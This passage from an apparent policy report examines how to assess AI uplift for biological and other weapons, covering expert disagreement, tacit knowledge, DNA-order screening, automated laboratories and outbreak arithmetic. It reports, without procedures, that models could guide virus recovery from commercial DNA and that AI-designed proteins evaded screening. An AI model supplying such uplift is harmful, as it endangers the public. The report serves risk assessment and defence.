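| Biological | 89 | 26% | 7% |
| Radiological | 42 | 7% | 23% |

The cut-off is lowest for the weapons past attackers had least success with, so a weapon with a poor record can trigger an alarm more easily. For example, the biological plans' 7% would have reached the radiological cut-off but was far below the biological one. The radiological cut-off is based on only three successful uses.

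The experts disagreed widely about physical difficulty. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while the terrorism and security experts gave them 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is below its 4% cut-off. Averaging the two would give about 11%, so whether the plans meet this cut-off depends on which experts' estimates are used. The biological plans would still have missed the separate cut-off for delivery.

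The estimates of success are opinions about written plans that nobody carried out. Gupta and colleagues accept this as unavoidable. Trials with harmless laboratory tasks, like Active Site's, could partly replace these opinions for the production stage, but nobody can ethically test the whole sequence.

### Separate estimates for separate actors

The framework leaves out skilled people on the grounds that they could already plan or carry out such attacks. Aum Shinrikyo's history gives reason to doubt this, because its biologists had university training, money and several years, and still failed. A model that corrected their mistakes might have made more difference than one that helped a beginner.

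Amazon's participants also had less training than the people in Anthropic's first threshold. They could be studying biology but could not have finished a degree in it, whereas Anthropic mentions people with undergraduate degrees. A finding of no material uplift for Amazon's participants therefore doesn't show whether the people in Anthropic's threshold would get material uplift.

In their September 2026 review, Chan and colleagues want researchers to estimate uplift separately for each kind of user. They suspect that people with basic university training gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill particular gaps. Aum's biologists fit this description fairly well. Experts in the relevant field would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

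The review also treats insiders separately, since they may already have a laboratory, materials and permission to use them. AI safeguards and customer checks do less to stop insiders. A single average across insiders and novices could hide this difference, because the same advice leaves them with very different amounts of work to do.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. They warn against comparing the results of studies that measured different things. Testing all five activities with several kinds of user would require many trials, so companies will probably have to test only the combinations that seem most dangerous.

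Some reported misuse suggests that uplift assessments should look beyond novices. The people Anthropic stopped in these cases were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) adds that the biological cases did not involve its strongest models. The company chose its most notable cases, so they can't show how common misuse by scientists is. Novices' questions may also look less serious and attract less attention.

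The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems can give expert-level laboratory instructions. It also found that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models could help novices make weapons. But it said it was difficult to tell how much material barriers still hold attackers back. The report came out in February 2026, so it does not cover the stronger models that Anthropic assessed that summer.

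### Can AI convey tacit knowledge?

This uncertainty comes partly from a dispute about laboratory skill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who studies science and security policy, think that assessments of new technology pay too little attention to how scientists work. In a 2018 article on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they argued that a tool's technical power is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it, because skills, teamwork and the organisation around the tool also matter.

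Vogel had earlier studied the first laboratory to build a virus from synthetic DNA, a result published in 2002. The work depended on practical skills that the laboratory had developed over many years, although the published method made it look like following a recipe. On this view, an AI model trained on every published method would still lack much of what made those methods work.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons work requires knowledge that nobody can put into words. They divide the work into "elements of success", which they claim AI models can describe in text. They found that three models from 2024 could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercial DNA. One was Llama 3.1, which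 its developer can't withdraw because its weights are public.

Brent and McKelvey also point to people who did difficult technical work without formal training, including Anders Behring Breivik, who built the Oslo bomb alone. His case shows that a determined person can learn a dangerous skill without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, where mistakes are harder to see. One success is also little evidence of how many others tried and failed.

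The two sides agree on more than they seem to. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account includes some tacit knowledge that people could put into words if they noticed someone needed it. A chatbot might supply much of this, especially if the user sends pictures of what went wrong. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the remaining skill a person needs and whether someone working alone can acquire it through practice.

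Brent and McKelvey tested whether the guidance was accurate, but not whether novices could follow it. Active Site tested novices, who mostly failed to complete the whole project but often learned individual techniques. Its trial therefore supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel on the whole project, and Brent and McKelvey on some of its parts.

A better test would give novices advice that experts had already checked and record where they still failed. If most succeeded, the barrier in 2025 was largely bad advice, but if most failed, practice would matter more.

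### Screening DNA orders

Many companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. Screening means comparing the order with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into physical material. An AI adviser can't supply that material, however good its advice is.

Screening DNA orders has an advantage that fertiliser controls lacked, because a DNA company receives an exact description of what it is making. A fertiliser seller can't tell from the product whether a buyer is a farmer or a bomb-maker. Customs officers can similarly recognise the Houthis' specialised missile parts by their design.

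The resemblance is only partial, because most screening looks for similarity to known hazards. Researchers have shown that AI-designed proteins can be harder for this screening to recognise. They disclosed the weakness responsibly, and revised systems detected far more of these proteins. Chan and colleagues want companies to screen for biological function as well, and to share information about suspicious customers. They also recommend building screening into the small synthesis machines that laboratories can own, because otherwise no outside company might see the sequence.

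Legal support for screening DNA orders has been uneven. In 2024 the United States made screening a condition for DNA bought with federal research money, but it did not require every company to screen every order. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain had voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would impose binding duties on companies, and soon afterwards American senators introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

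Neither proposal was law at the beginning of 2026. An assessment that counts screening as protection should therefore state which country's rules it assumes, as of what date, and which actors those rules would stop. Screening could seriously hinder a novice who has to order everything, but an insider may already have access to the same items.

### Automated and contract laboratories

Automated laboratories could weaken the barrier that screening leaves in place. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. In the BioMARS project, AI systems and a two-armed robot grew cells about as well as people did by hand. Many of Active Site's novices failed at similar work.

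The comparison makes the robots look more capable than they are, because specialists had set them up and supplied suitable materials. Hands-on skill may no longer be the main constraint for someone with access to a working system, but the cost and difficulty of getting the equipment could be a new barrier for those without it.

An attacker who hired a contract laboratory, which does experiments for paying customers, would not even need to own the equipment. The attacker would gain skilled staff but lose secrecy, because the laboratory could ask what the work is for. Aum avoided this exchange when it kept better-qualified people out of its programme. How much protection this gives depends on whether the laboratory checks its customers and understands their requests.

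Chan and colleagues place automated experiments in their highest risk category because the danger grows as people supervise less. They recommend human approval before hazardous steps and detailed records of what the system does. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that completes the full cycle through connected equipment. Before that point, testing the model alone could miss a large change in how useful it is to an attacker. For example, the opening of a cheap public laboratory makes the model more useful without changing its test scores.

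### What the record of other weapons offers an assessor

The earlier cases suggest that scenarios should specify an actor's skill, space, time and access to materials separately, as well as education. An assessor who called both the IRA and Aum "well-resourced groups" would miss what made their results different.

Uplift measurements are also more useful when researchers first identify what most limits the actor. A large improvement in written plans may change very little for an actor who has good information but can't get materials, while a small improvement could be decisive for an insider who lacks only the solution to one technical problem. Stage-by-stage scores like Amazon's help identify the limit, provided that researchers don't reduce them to a single verdict.

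Barriers also change as people adapt. The IRA replaced its explosives within months, and the Houthis went from receiving finished weapons to assembling their own over several years. A trial that lasts a day or eight weeks can't measure this adaptation. Assessors could at least state how long they expect a barrier to last and repeat the assessment when the supply of materials or laboratory services changes, as well as when a new model comes out.

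Some lessons from drones and explosives don't apply to biological weapons. Armed groups could buy nearly finished drones and learn from visible failures, but a biological attacker mostly lacks these advantages. The quick progress of drone groups is therefore a poor guide to how quickly biological attackers would progress. Their slow start isn't very reassuring either, because a biological attacker might need to succeed only once.

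The harm from a contagious disease can also have little to do with how much of the agent an attacker produces. Halving the number of drones roughly halves the largest attack. But suppose an attacker infects ten people with a disease, and each case leads to two more. The tenth round of infection would produce 10,240 new cases. If the attacker had infected only five people, the outbreak would reach that number one round later. These numbers are invented, and real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but a limit on production would mostly just delay the outbreak a little.

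This applies only when each case causes more than one other on average. If each case caused only half a case on average, ten initial infections would lead to about 20 in total and five to about 10, so quantity would matter again. Toxins and anthrax, which Aum tried to make, don't normally spread between people. Large-scale production remains a barrier for such weapons, and Russell's argument about industrial supply applies to them fairly well.

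Current thresholds only partly reflect the difference between agents that spread and agents that don't. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses COVID-19 as its measure of damage, which suits an agent that spreads. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum of 100 casualties for every kind of mass-casualty attack they tested, whether or not the harm could grow afterwards. None of the 89 biological plots in their database reached that minimum, so we can't use past plots to directly estimate how likely a deliberate epidemic is or how large it could become.
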